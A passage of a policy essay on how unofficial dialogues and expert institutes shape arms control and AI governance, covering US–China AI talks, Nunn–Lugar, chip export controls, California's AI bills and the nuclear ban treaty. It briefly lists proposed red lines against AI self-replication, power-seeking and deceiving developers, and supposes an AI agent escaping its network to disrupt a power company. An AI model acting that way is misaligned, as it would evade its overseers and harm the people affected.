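This was worth doing because governments define autonomous weapons differently. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human action. In a paper for UN talks in 2018, China used a much narrower definition, which covers only weapons that nobody can intervene in at any stage or switch off once they have started. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch is autonomous under the American definition but not the Chinese one. If the two governments agreed to ban "autonomous weapons" without noticing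 this difference, they would be agreeing to ban different sets of weapons.

By June 2026 the two teams had held 14 rounds and issued three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They still found some subjects hard to discuss. At the Brookings event, a journalist asked how the two armed forces differed in their use of AI, and at first nobody answered. Schneider then said that the United States had published its policies and that the group was still waiting for China to do the same.

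### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their official accounts of the meeting. It was the first joint commitment by the two countries' leaders about AI and nuclear weapons.

People involved in unofficial talks have claimed some credit for the presidents' statement. Colin Kahl, who led the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said the teams had agreed on human control of nuclear launches, among other points, and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped fund the dialogue, went further, crediting the progress to the glossary. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that the statement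 "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

The public record gives the following order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The United States commits itself to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons; Britain and France make similar commitments |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi endorse official talks on AI |
| Spring 2024 | Brookings reports that the two unofficial teams agree that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons |
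| May 2024 | A State Department official publicly asks China and Russia to match the Western commitments; American and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva |
| August 2024 | Brookings and CISS publish their glossary |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make their statement in Lima |

The unofficial teams published their agreement on the principle at least six months before the presidents agreed to it, which is better evidence than most dialogues have. But the American government had already adopted the same principle in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. Kahl was then under secretary of defense for policy, and his office was responsible for the review. Brookings does not say when the two teams reached their agreement, so the idea could have passed from the Pentagon to the dialogue, perhaps through Kahl, as easily as from the dialogue to the Pentagon.

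Forrest's claim about the glossary is the weakest, because the teams published it after they had agreed on nuclear control. The work on definitions might have helped them reach that agreement, but nobody at the event explained how.

China first endorsed the principle at the highest level in November 2024. Official diplomacy is one explanation, since the American government had openly asked for this. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter about AI safety in China, credits the official meeting in Geneva with producing the statement. But Ryan Hass of Brookings, who worked on China in the Obama White House, calls that meeting "shambolic" in the institution's *From Geneva* and says the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Hass helps run the unofficial dialogue, so he is not neutral. If he is right, though,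 the Geneva meeting alone probably doesn't explain the statement, and the officials who prepared the Lima summit must have done much of the work.

China also gave up little. Its leaders have always kept tight control over nuclear weapons and had no obvious wish to let a computer launch them. The statement includes no means of verification, and it does not prevent either country from using AI to detect an incoming attack or to advise the people deciding how to respond. Sun Chenghao of CISS, a contributor to the report by Xiao and colleagues, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries identify the risks at each step of a nuclear decision and agree on limits.

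The evidence supports the modest claim that unofficial talks gave Chinese experts several years to consider the principle and to tell their government that the Americans took it seriously. Shanahan's stronger claim, that there would have been no statement without the talks, would need evidence from inside the Chinese government, such as a record of officials citing the talks when they decided to agree.

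### The official talks of 2026

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams continued their dialogue, holding three rounds between January 2025 and June 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement gave no details of what it would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, and that talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

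Chinese experts had proposals ready. In an article published on 12 May, just before Trump arrived, Xiao Qian called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrower steps. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, these included technical exchanges on AI safety testing, joint exercises, talks about terminology and a channel between the governments for communicating about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also proposed ways to report incidents, but warned that China would not accept risk assessment rules written by the United States alone.

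Xiao wants a channel because a government may mistake a malfunction for an attack. For example, a Chinese AI agent meant to look for weaknesses in its owner's network might escape and disrupt an American power company. American officials would see an intrusion from China and might retaliate. A quick message from Beijing could give them a reason to wait, if they believed it. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, had a similar purpose.

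The governments agreed to create such a channel during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials from both countries had already discussed in New York early warnings and sharing information about AI risks. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

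The White House and the Chinese government issued almost identical announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The most obvious difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, where the Chinese text had "AI". The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government promised it "in" November. Neither announcement defined an incident or specified who would answer a call.

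The channel matches what Xiao had asked for in May, and Tsinghua's researchers have good access to Chinese officials. But other researchers in both countries had also suggested AI hotlines, and the 1963 precedent is well known. In *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), three specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that works on crisis communications, describe the plan as one that US officials had announced before the leaders met. The article's title calls for "a habit of talking", since officials who have never used a channel may not trust it in an emergency.

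In October Brookings held a discussion of how the official dialogue could work (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). On 11 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the next meeting, in Shenzhen, to share methods of testing AI and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

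The result was less specific. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but mentions no agreement about military operations. Neither article reports any progress on shared testing methods or the alert channel.

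If Bessent's account is accurate, the new commitment goes well beyond the one in Lima because it covers conventional war. Both governments put the same principle in writing in Lima, whereas the record for Shenzhen consists of one official's description on television and a vaguer Chinese sentence that is open to many readings. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the commitment would work. "Major" and "involved" would both need definitions, and the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary began that kind of work.

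### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble Pugwash more closely, because most of the participants are scientists and they publish joint statements under their own names. Conveners have included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the last two of whom work at Tsinghua University. The group first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford.

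At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants compared their task with the cooperation between scientists and governments that helped to prevent nuclear war. They proposed five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without human approval
- seeking to increase its own power and influence
- helping people to make weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own
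- deceiving its developers about its abilities or its likelihood of crossing the other lines

Later statements, from Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, called for research on verification and for developers to show that their systems would stay under human control.

A signed statement shows officials and journalists that leading Chinese and Western scientists share a concern, which a confidential dialogue cannot do. But people can sign only what they are willing to defend in public at home. The scientists also say less about how a government would enforce a red line than the Pugwash group did in 1962, when it proposed a particular instrument that negotiators could put in a letter. The American and Chinese announcements of September 2026 included none of the five limits. They expressed the same general worry about the risks of AI, but by then many politicians and company executives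 who had never heard of the dialogues shared it.

### Experts close to the state

Chinese institutes that take part in these dialogues are closer to their government than most American ones. Tsinghua is a state university, and a former vice foreign minister helped found CISS. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which also regularly takes part in foreign dialogues, is widely reported to be part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Its researchers may know what their government thinks, but a visitor cannot easily tell a personal opinion from an official message.

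In her essay for the report by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao writes that Beijing has repeatedly shown its openness to cooperation and that Washington needs "a shift in mindset". She may well believe this, but it is also the Chinese government's position. The Chinese participants disagree with one another more freely on technical questions. At the Brookings event, Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, while Xiao said that some Chinese scientists strongly believed they would.

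Evangelista's work on the Soviet Union suggests that this closeness can be useful. Velikhov was valuable to American scientists because he could talk to Gorbachev, and a Chinese scholar with no connections in Beijing could not pass ideas on to officials. The danger is that foreigners hear the government's position while officials in Beijing hear nothing new. The case that a dialogue had influence would be stronger if Chinese policy had moved towards a position that participants had previously argued for against their own government's line. The statement on nuclear weapons is not such a case, because nobody has shown that the Chinese government ever opposed the principle.

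Many of the Americans are also close to government. Kahl, Hass and Edelman all served in it, and that experience helps them judge which ideas officials could use. But they are freer to criticise the current president, and the administration has less reason to listen to people who served its opponents.

### When governments close the door

Dialogues with Russian experts have become much harder to hold since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Western sanctions cut many Russian banks off from international payments, and direct flights between Russia and most Western countries stopped. An institute that wants to invite a Russian specialist has to check whether the guest or their employer is on a sanctions list, and may decide that the legal risk is too great. In April 2022 the Russian government also closed the Moscow office of the Carnegie Endowment, which had brought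 Russian and Western arms control experts together since the 1990s.

The loss of unofficial meetings matters more because official contacts have also shrunk. During the Cold War, official and unofficial contacts rarely stopped at the same time for long. In 1968, for example, Pugwash kept meeting when the governments had stopped. After New START expired in February 2026, Russian and American experts had few of their old meetings left to discuss what might replace it.

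Xiao said that sanctions have affected talks with China too, and that each new round of sanctions made the dialogue with Brookings harder. The talks survived partly because they took place in neutral countries and both governments tolerated them. Either government could have stopped them by refusing to let its citizens travel.

Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, takes part in an unofficial dialogue on economics that includes AI. He told NPR in September 2026 that such talks help each side understand the other's limits and likely reactions, but need some support from both governments to work. In his view, they can gain time and help prepare for official contacts but cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

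The history of the AI talks supports Kennedy's view. For two years the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, which had already prepared a glossary and a list of topics, urged their governments to talk. The official dialogue resumed only when Trump and Xi wanted it for their own reasons.

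## How institutes help write programmes, laws and treaties

Participants in an unofficial dialogue can offer officials ideas, but the officials write the policy. Some researchers also help write the programme, law or treaty. They may work quietly with a few legislators or officials who have the power to adopt a text, or campaign publicly alongside sympathetic governments, most of which do not have the weapon in question.

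### The Nunn–Lugar programme

In the autumn of 1991 the Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and was breaking up. According to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), 3,429 of the long-range warheads were in republics other than Russia. After hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin, both Democrats, proposed using Pentagon money for humanitarian aid and to help store and dismantle Soviet weapons. The White House gave them little support, and many members of Congress objected to foreign aid.

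A Harvard team led by the physicist Ashton Carter had just finished a study of the same danger, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. It explained how Moscow could lose control of its weapons through revolution, civil disorder or the secession of republics, and recommended an American assistance programme. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, had paid for the research. Carter later recalled that the team had "the study but not yet the audience". *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) collects participants' accounts of what followed.

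| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late October | Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister for atomic energy, asks a group of senators for help with storing and dismantling warheads |
| 13 November | Nunn and Aspin withdraw their plan |
| 19 November | Carter briefs Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar |
| 21 November | Carter briefs 16 senators over breakfast; Harvard releases the study |
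| 25 November | The Senate passes the Nunn–Lugar amendment by 86 votes to 8 |
| 12 December | President George H. W. Bush signs it into law |

David Hamburg, the Carnegie Corporation's president, arranged the meeting on 19 November. Afterwards, Carter stayed with three U.S. Senate aides to start writing the bill. Two days later 15 senators asked for up to $500 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet 'Loose Nukes'* reported. In the Senate debate, Robert Byrd presented the money as a way to reduce the danger of proliferation, which was easier to defend than aid. The Senate approved $500 million. The law let the Pentagon transfer $400 million from its other accounts in the first year, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticised the programme as wasteful.

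By December 2009 the programme had helped deactivate 7,514 warheads and eliminate 768 land-based long-range missiles, 651 submarine missiles, 155 bombers and 32 submarines. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up all their warheads by the end of 1996. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2012), which Nunn co-founded, points out that the three had held more weapons than Britain, France and China combined. American money alone did not produce these totals, because START I already required Russia to destroy many of the missiles and bombers.

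### What the Harvard study changed

Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. The evidence is a comparison of events before and after Carter briefed the senators. One plan failed before the briefing, and a similar plan passed easily twelve days after that failure. Nunn and Lugar called this the most abrupt change of opinion they had seen in the Senate.

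But other things changed in those twelve days. Nunn had gained a Republican partner, and the new plan concentrated on weapons. Soviet officials had also been in Washington asking for help, and an article written soon afterwards, *So Little Time, So Many Weapons, So Much to Do*, links the vote to their visit. Lugar suggested in 1999 that the Russian warnings had prompted the law. The warnings cannot be the whole explanation, since Mikhailov had made his appeal three weeks before the first plan failed.

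Aides to Senators Nunn and Lugar were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived. A member of the Harvard team who later worked at the National Security Council said that Congress might have lacked the content for a bill without the team's work, but that the researchers could never have turned their ideas into law without the senators. This account seems fair, but most of the testimony comes from participants or the foundations that paid for the work, and Soskis could not establish how much of the law came from the study.

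If the study mainly saved time, its value depends on how much harm a delay would have done. Congress was about to adjourn for the year, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December. Soskis thinks a later law might have left nuclear material unsecured. But the Pentagon spent little of the money in 1992, and by May of that year Russia had brought the smaller battlefield weapons home from the other republics. Passing the law early probably mattered more because it gave American diplomats something to offer Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan in return for the long-range warheads.

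The briefing, which took a morning, followed years of preparation. The Carnegie Corporation had funded research on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, and in 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave Brookings $5 million, much of it for related work. The foundations also paid for meetings at which the researchers got to know Nunn and Lugar. In March 1992 Carnegie helped pay for the senators to visit Russia and Ukraine with Carter and William Perry of Stanford. After the visit, Congress widened the programme to include housing for retired Soviet missile officers. Carter and Perry both later ran the programme from inside the Pentagon.

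Researchers have drafted other nuclear texts in this way. Bunn and Roth report in *The Past and Potential Role of Civil Society in Nuclear Security* that outside groups wrote most of a joint pledge to use less highly enriched uranium, which several governments made at the nuclear security summits of 2010 to 2016. Bunn and a colleague were also the first to suggest the main commitment of the 2010 summit, a four-year effort to secure nuclear material around the world.

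A government's decision to adopt an idea does not show that the idea was good. A National Academy of Sciences study that Bunn directed recommended two ways to dispose of surplus plutonium, including turning it into reactor fuel. The government tried this, but the cost rose sharply, and other outside groups helped persuade the government to stop. Bunn and Roth acknowledge that such groups do not bear the costs of what they propose.

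### Chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines used to make advanced chips. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips, since training a large model depends on both. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a chip with slower connections that the rule did not cover. The department extended the restrictions to it a year later.

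CSET, the Georgetown centre, had been studying the chip industry since 2019. In a series of papers, Saif Khan and colleagues traced which countries made each type of chipmaking machine and showed that American, Dutch and Japanese firms dominated several steps. This showed officials where controls could be effective. In June 2022 other CSET researchers examined Chinese military purchasing records and found that American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips they could identify, which gave officials a military reason to impose controls.

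Khan had favoured broad limits on chipmaking machines but narrower ones on chips, aimed at particular users, because China would have less reason to build its own industry if it could keep buying chips from abroad. The Commerce Department's rule instead applied the chip limits to all of China. The Trump administration had pressed the Netherlands to withhold ASML's most advanced machine from China before CSET published on the subject, and in 2020 it had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made with American tools. CSET therefore probably supplied the detail that let officials extend an existing policy to AI, and by 2022 several of its former researchers were among those officials.

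A department can issue such a rule without a vote in Congress, but a later administration can loosen it just as easily. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip well above the 2022 limits, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The next month, the Commerce Department began considering these sales case by case. Nunn and Lugar's programme had a firmer legal basis and continued under presidents of both parties for two decades.

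### California's two bills

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, a safety law for frontier AI. The advocacy arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. In California a sponsor is an outside group that formally backs a bill and often helps draft it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener accepted several, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law based on the size and cost of models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

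Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill; Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their June 2025 report recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify", a Russian proverb that Reagan had often quoted about arms control. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, announced in July that he was rewriting a smaller bill, SB 53, to draw on their recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

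| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plans | Developers must write one, follow it and be able to shut the model down | Developers must publish one and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
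| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| If a model causes a disaster | The state can sue for penalties tied to the cost of training | No special liability; fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the loss of stronger provisions in SB 53 to lobbying by technology companies. The July version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The state must therefore rely mostly on what a company and its employees disclose to check whether the company follows its published plan.

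As in 1991, a broad plan failed, experts produced a report, and a narrower plan passed. In both cases it is hard to tell how much the experts' arguments helped and how much the narrower scope did. Newsom also chose the experts himself, and a group led partly by an opponent of SB 1047 was unlikely to revive it. The Center for AI Safety's advocates still had some lasting effect, because their bill forced the governor to say what he would accept, and parts of it, including whistleblower protections, survived in SB 53.

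The two measures faced very different opposition. Few American companies stood to lose from Nunn and Lugar's programme, and some earned money from it as contractors. SB 1047 would have regulated AI developers, who knew more than legislators about what its requirements would involve, so their objections carried weight even with officials who wanted a law.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that are also built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a draft federal bill would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but no one had formally introduced it when the article appeared. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026)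 argues that the way California carries out its law will affect AI policy elsewhere. Cuéllar co-wrote that report, so it benefits from inside knowledge but is not an independent assessment of his group's advice.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Campaigners for a nuclear ban had little hope of persuading the governments that owned the weapons, so they worked with those that did not. Moorjani (2022) explains in *The Role of Civil Society in Reducing Nuclear Dangers* that an international federation of physicians founded the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007. Its organisers thought the nuclear powers had too much control over official disarmament talks, and they wanted to shift the debate from state security to the people a nuclear explosion would kill or injure.

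In 2010, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on a document that mentioned the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then took up the subject at conferences in 2013 and 2014. Doctors presented estimates of the famine that smoke from burning cities could cause, and the Red Cross reported that no organisation could give adequate help after a nuclear explosion. Chatham House published a study of 13 occasions since 1962 when nuclear weapons were nearly used.

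This research gave sympathetic governments a reason to negotiate without the nuclear powers, though it did not include treaty text. They negotiated at the United Nations, where a majority could approve the result. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, owning, using or threatening to use them. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, and the treaty came into force in January 2021.

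allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that the treaty now has 75 parties and another 26 signatories. Together they make up more than half the world's countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that allies under American nuclear protection, including the NATO countries, Japan and South Korea, have not joined either.

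The parties to the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference from 30 November to 4 December 2026. In their final statement, quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". They also agreed on a system to help victims of nuclear weapons and tests but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

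### Krause's criticism and the case for stigma

Keith Krause, a political scientist at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, argues that campaigns of this kind succeed where least is at stake. The prohibition treaty fits his argument well, since most of the states that joined had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, the model for many later campaigns, also fits. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states accepted that ban when mines seemed to matter little to their defence, and decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.

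New Zealand is a partial exception. Moorjani describes how decades of protest led its government to refuse entry to a nuclear-capable American warship in the 1980s, even though the United States suspended its promise to defend the country. Losing that promise was a sacrifice, but a remote island state with no hostile neighbour could do without it more easily than Poland could.

Campaigners reply that they aim to stigmatise nuclear weapons, and that a treaty can do this before any nuclear power signs it. ICAN wanted to create a norm that the nuclear powers would eventually have to acknowledge. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* explains that the treaty's members believe it closes a legal gap, because they argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty never expressly outlawed the weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the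 TPNW* (2026) argues that every state that joins the treaty, or merely stops opposing it, adds to the political pressure.

Some signs of stigma have appeared outside government. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its investments in companies that make nuclear weapons. But the Ban Monitor itself reports that the nine nuclear powers are investing heavily in their arsenals and that many of the 33 allied states they protect are taking a more direct part in nuclear activities. Russia's war in Ukraine probably explains more of this trend than any failure by campaigners, but the trend suggests that the norm is weak where states feel threatened.

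The Ban Monitor also points out that countries have joined the treaty about as fast as they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on biological weapons, though from a lower base. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain belonged to both of those treaties from the day they came into force. Supporters of the stigma theory can always say that a norm needs more time, so it would help if they named a change they expect in a nuclear power's behaviour and a date by which they expect it.

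### Autonomous weapons

In 2012 human rights and disarmament groups formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Several of its members had worked on the landmine ban. That November, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Governments began discussing the subject in Geneva in 2014.

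These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. The United States, Russia and China all take part, but any one of them can block a decision. The proposals for the convention's review conference in November 2026 show how the need for consensus affects a text.

| Proposal | Timetable | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, early October | 25 days of negotiation in 2027 | A draft protocol in 2027 |
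| The committee's designated chair, 23 October | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Decision of the conference, 21 November | Two years of work, in 2027 and 2028 | An "instrument" that may or may not be binding |

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the earlier proposals, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the outcome. The United States wanted voluntary rules, and Russia said existing humanitarian law was enough. The Swiss government called the decision a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

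On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of supporters, but Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting such an agreement or being open to negotiating one, which is a looser test.

The campaign could still leave the consensus talks and seek a treaty among willing states, as opponents of landmines and nuclear weapons did. It would probably get stronger wording, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would stay out. This difficulty follows from Krause's argument, because armies already use AI to choose targets and regard it as an advantage they cannot give up alone. The case for leaving is still better than it was for nuclear weapons, because many countries can build or buy autonomous weapons. A treaty without the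 great powers would therefore bind some states that might otherwise use them.

### The call for AI red lines

In September 2025, during the annual meeting of world leaders at the UN, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Three research organisations coordinated the appeal: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The appeal gave examples of possible limits, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without human control, but left the choice of limits to governments.

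With less than a month to go, governments have no such agreement, though the phrase "red lines" has entered official language. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, pressed for AI red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). But in his speech to the General Assembly that month, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

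In November Guterres asked governments to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems, and he repeated his call for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Even if governments meet his timetable, the framework would come almost a year after the campaigners' deadline and might contain no red lines.

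The organisers borrowed the public appeal, the famous signatories and the setting at the UN from earlier disarmament campaigns, but they lacked two of ICAN's advantages. ICAN asked for a complete ban on a weapon that everyone could recognise, whereas a limit on what AI may do needs a definition and a test, and researchers do not yet agree on either. ICAN also had testimony from survivors and their families. Setsuko Thurlow, who saw the bombing of Hiroshima at 13, spoke at the treaty's review conference in 2026. Karina Lester, whose father lost his sight in a British nuclear test in Australia, described this in an interview with Democracy Now!. Frontier AI has no comparable history of mass casualties, so campaigners have to argue mainly from forecasts.

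Most countries also have no frontier AI developer and could accept red lines while giving up almost nothing, so Krause's objection applies here too. A treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly all of the companies it was meant to restrain. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have more influence over AI than non-nuclear states ever had over warheads, because they make machines, memory or chips that developers need. But all four depend on the United States for their security, and the Netherlands cast the only vote against the nuclear ban.

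## Who works at the institutes and who pays for them

A researcher who drafts a law or treaty needs an official to adopt it, and in the United States the researcher may later become that official. A new president fills about 4,000 federal posts, roughly 1,300 of which need Senate approval, and many appointees to foreign policy and defence jobs come from institutes and universities. A new British government draws its ministers from Parliament and appoints just over a hundred special advisers, while career civil servants keep nearly all the other senior posts.

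### Moving in and out of office

Gary Samore was a civil servant under three presidents, worked for two institutes and the MacArthur Foundation, and then coordinated arms control policy in Barack Obama's White House. Samore explains in *Making a Difference* that in most countries, academics and officials stay in their own professions until they retire. In Washington, each change of administration brings experts into government and sends former officials to institutes, where they wait for their next government job. Foundations pay for much of this by funding the institutes and policy schools. Samore notes that the foundations benefit too, because the experts they support are "more likely to return your phone call when they're back in government".

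RAND staff made the best-known early move from a policy institute into government. Charles Hitch, who had run RAND's economics department, became Pentagon comptroller under Robert McNamara in 1961. He introduced a budget system that grouped weapons by purpose, so that Air Force missiles and Navy submarines competed for the same money. Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, ran the office that used "assured destruction" as the standard for deciding how many missiles were enough. Their Pentagon jobs let them make the armed services use methods they could only recommend while at RAND.

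People also returned from government to the institutes. Henry Rowen, who had written with Wohlstetter, worked at the Pentagon under McNamara and became RAND's president in 1967. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had also worked at both the Pentagon and RAND, copied a secret Pentagon history of the Vietnam War held at RAND and gave it to newspapers in 1971. Rowen left the presidency after the leak.

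William Perry ran Pentagon research under President Jimmy Carter, moved to Stanford, and returned to become secretary of defense in 1994. Ashton Carter left Harvard for the Pentagon in 1993, where he managed the Nunn–Lugar programme he had helped draft. He went back to Harvard, rejoined the government in 2009 and became secretary of defense in 2015.

Obama's nuclear policy shows how much this movement between institutes and government can achieve. In January 2007 Perry, Sam Nunn, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz published a newspaper article calling for steps towards a world without nuclear weapons. Ivo Daalder of Brookings and Brooke Anderson of the Nuclear Threat Initiative then led a group of experts who turned the idea into speeches and policy papers for Obama's campaign. Daalder became ambassador to NATO, and Rose Gottemoeller of the Carnegie Endowment, who had joined a conference on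 the proposals, became the chief American negotiator of New START. According to Samore, most of the campaign's proposals appeared in Obama's Prague speech of April 2009.

An analyst in office can bring an idea to the president, but generals and foreign governments may still reject it, as happened with several of these proposals. The speech left out a plan to work with Russia on giving leaders more time to decide whether to launch, because both countries' armed forces were wary of it. Russia refused to include stored and tactical warheads in New START, and Pakistan blocked talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons.

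Jason Matheny is the clearest example in AI of someone moving between government and policy institutes. He directed the research agency of the US intelligence services until 2018, founded CSET the next year, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and took over RAND in 2022. In October 2023 he told colleagues at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Matheny had reason to play up RAND's influence in front of staff, but he had left the White House only the year before and knew the people involved. At the end of October, Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. President Trump revoked the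 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### Training future officials

Institutes also prepare younger people for these careers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) started its Project on Nuclear Issues in 2003, when many experts from the Cold War were nearing retirement. Graduate students and young professionals come to Washington for monthly workshops over about six months, meet senior officials and write a research paper. The project gives them contacts and knowledge, but they have to find their own jobs.

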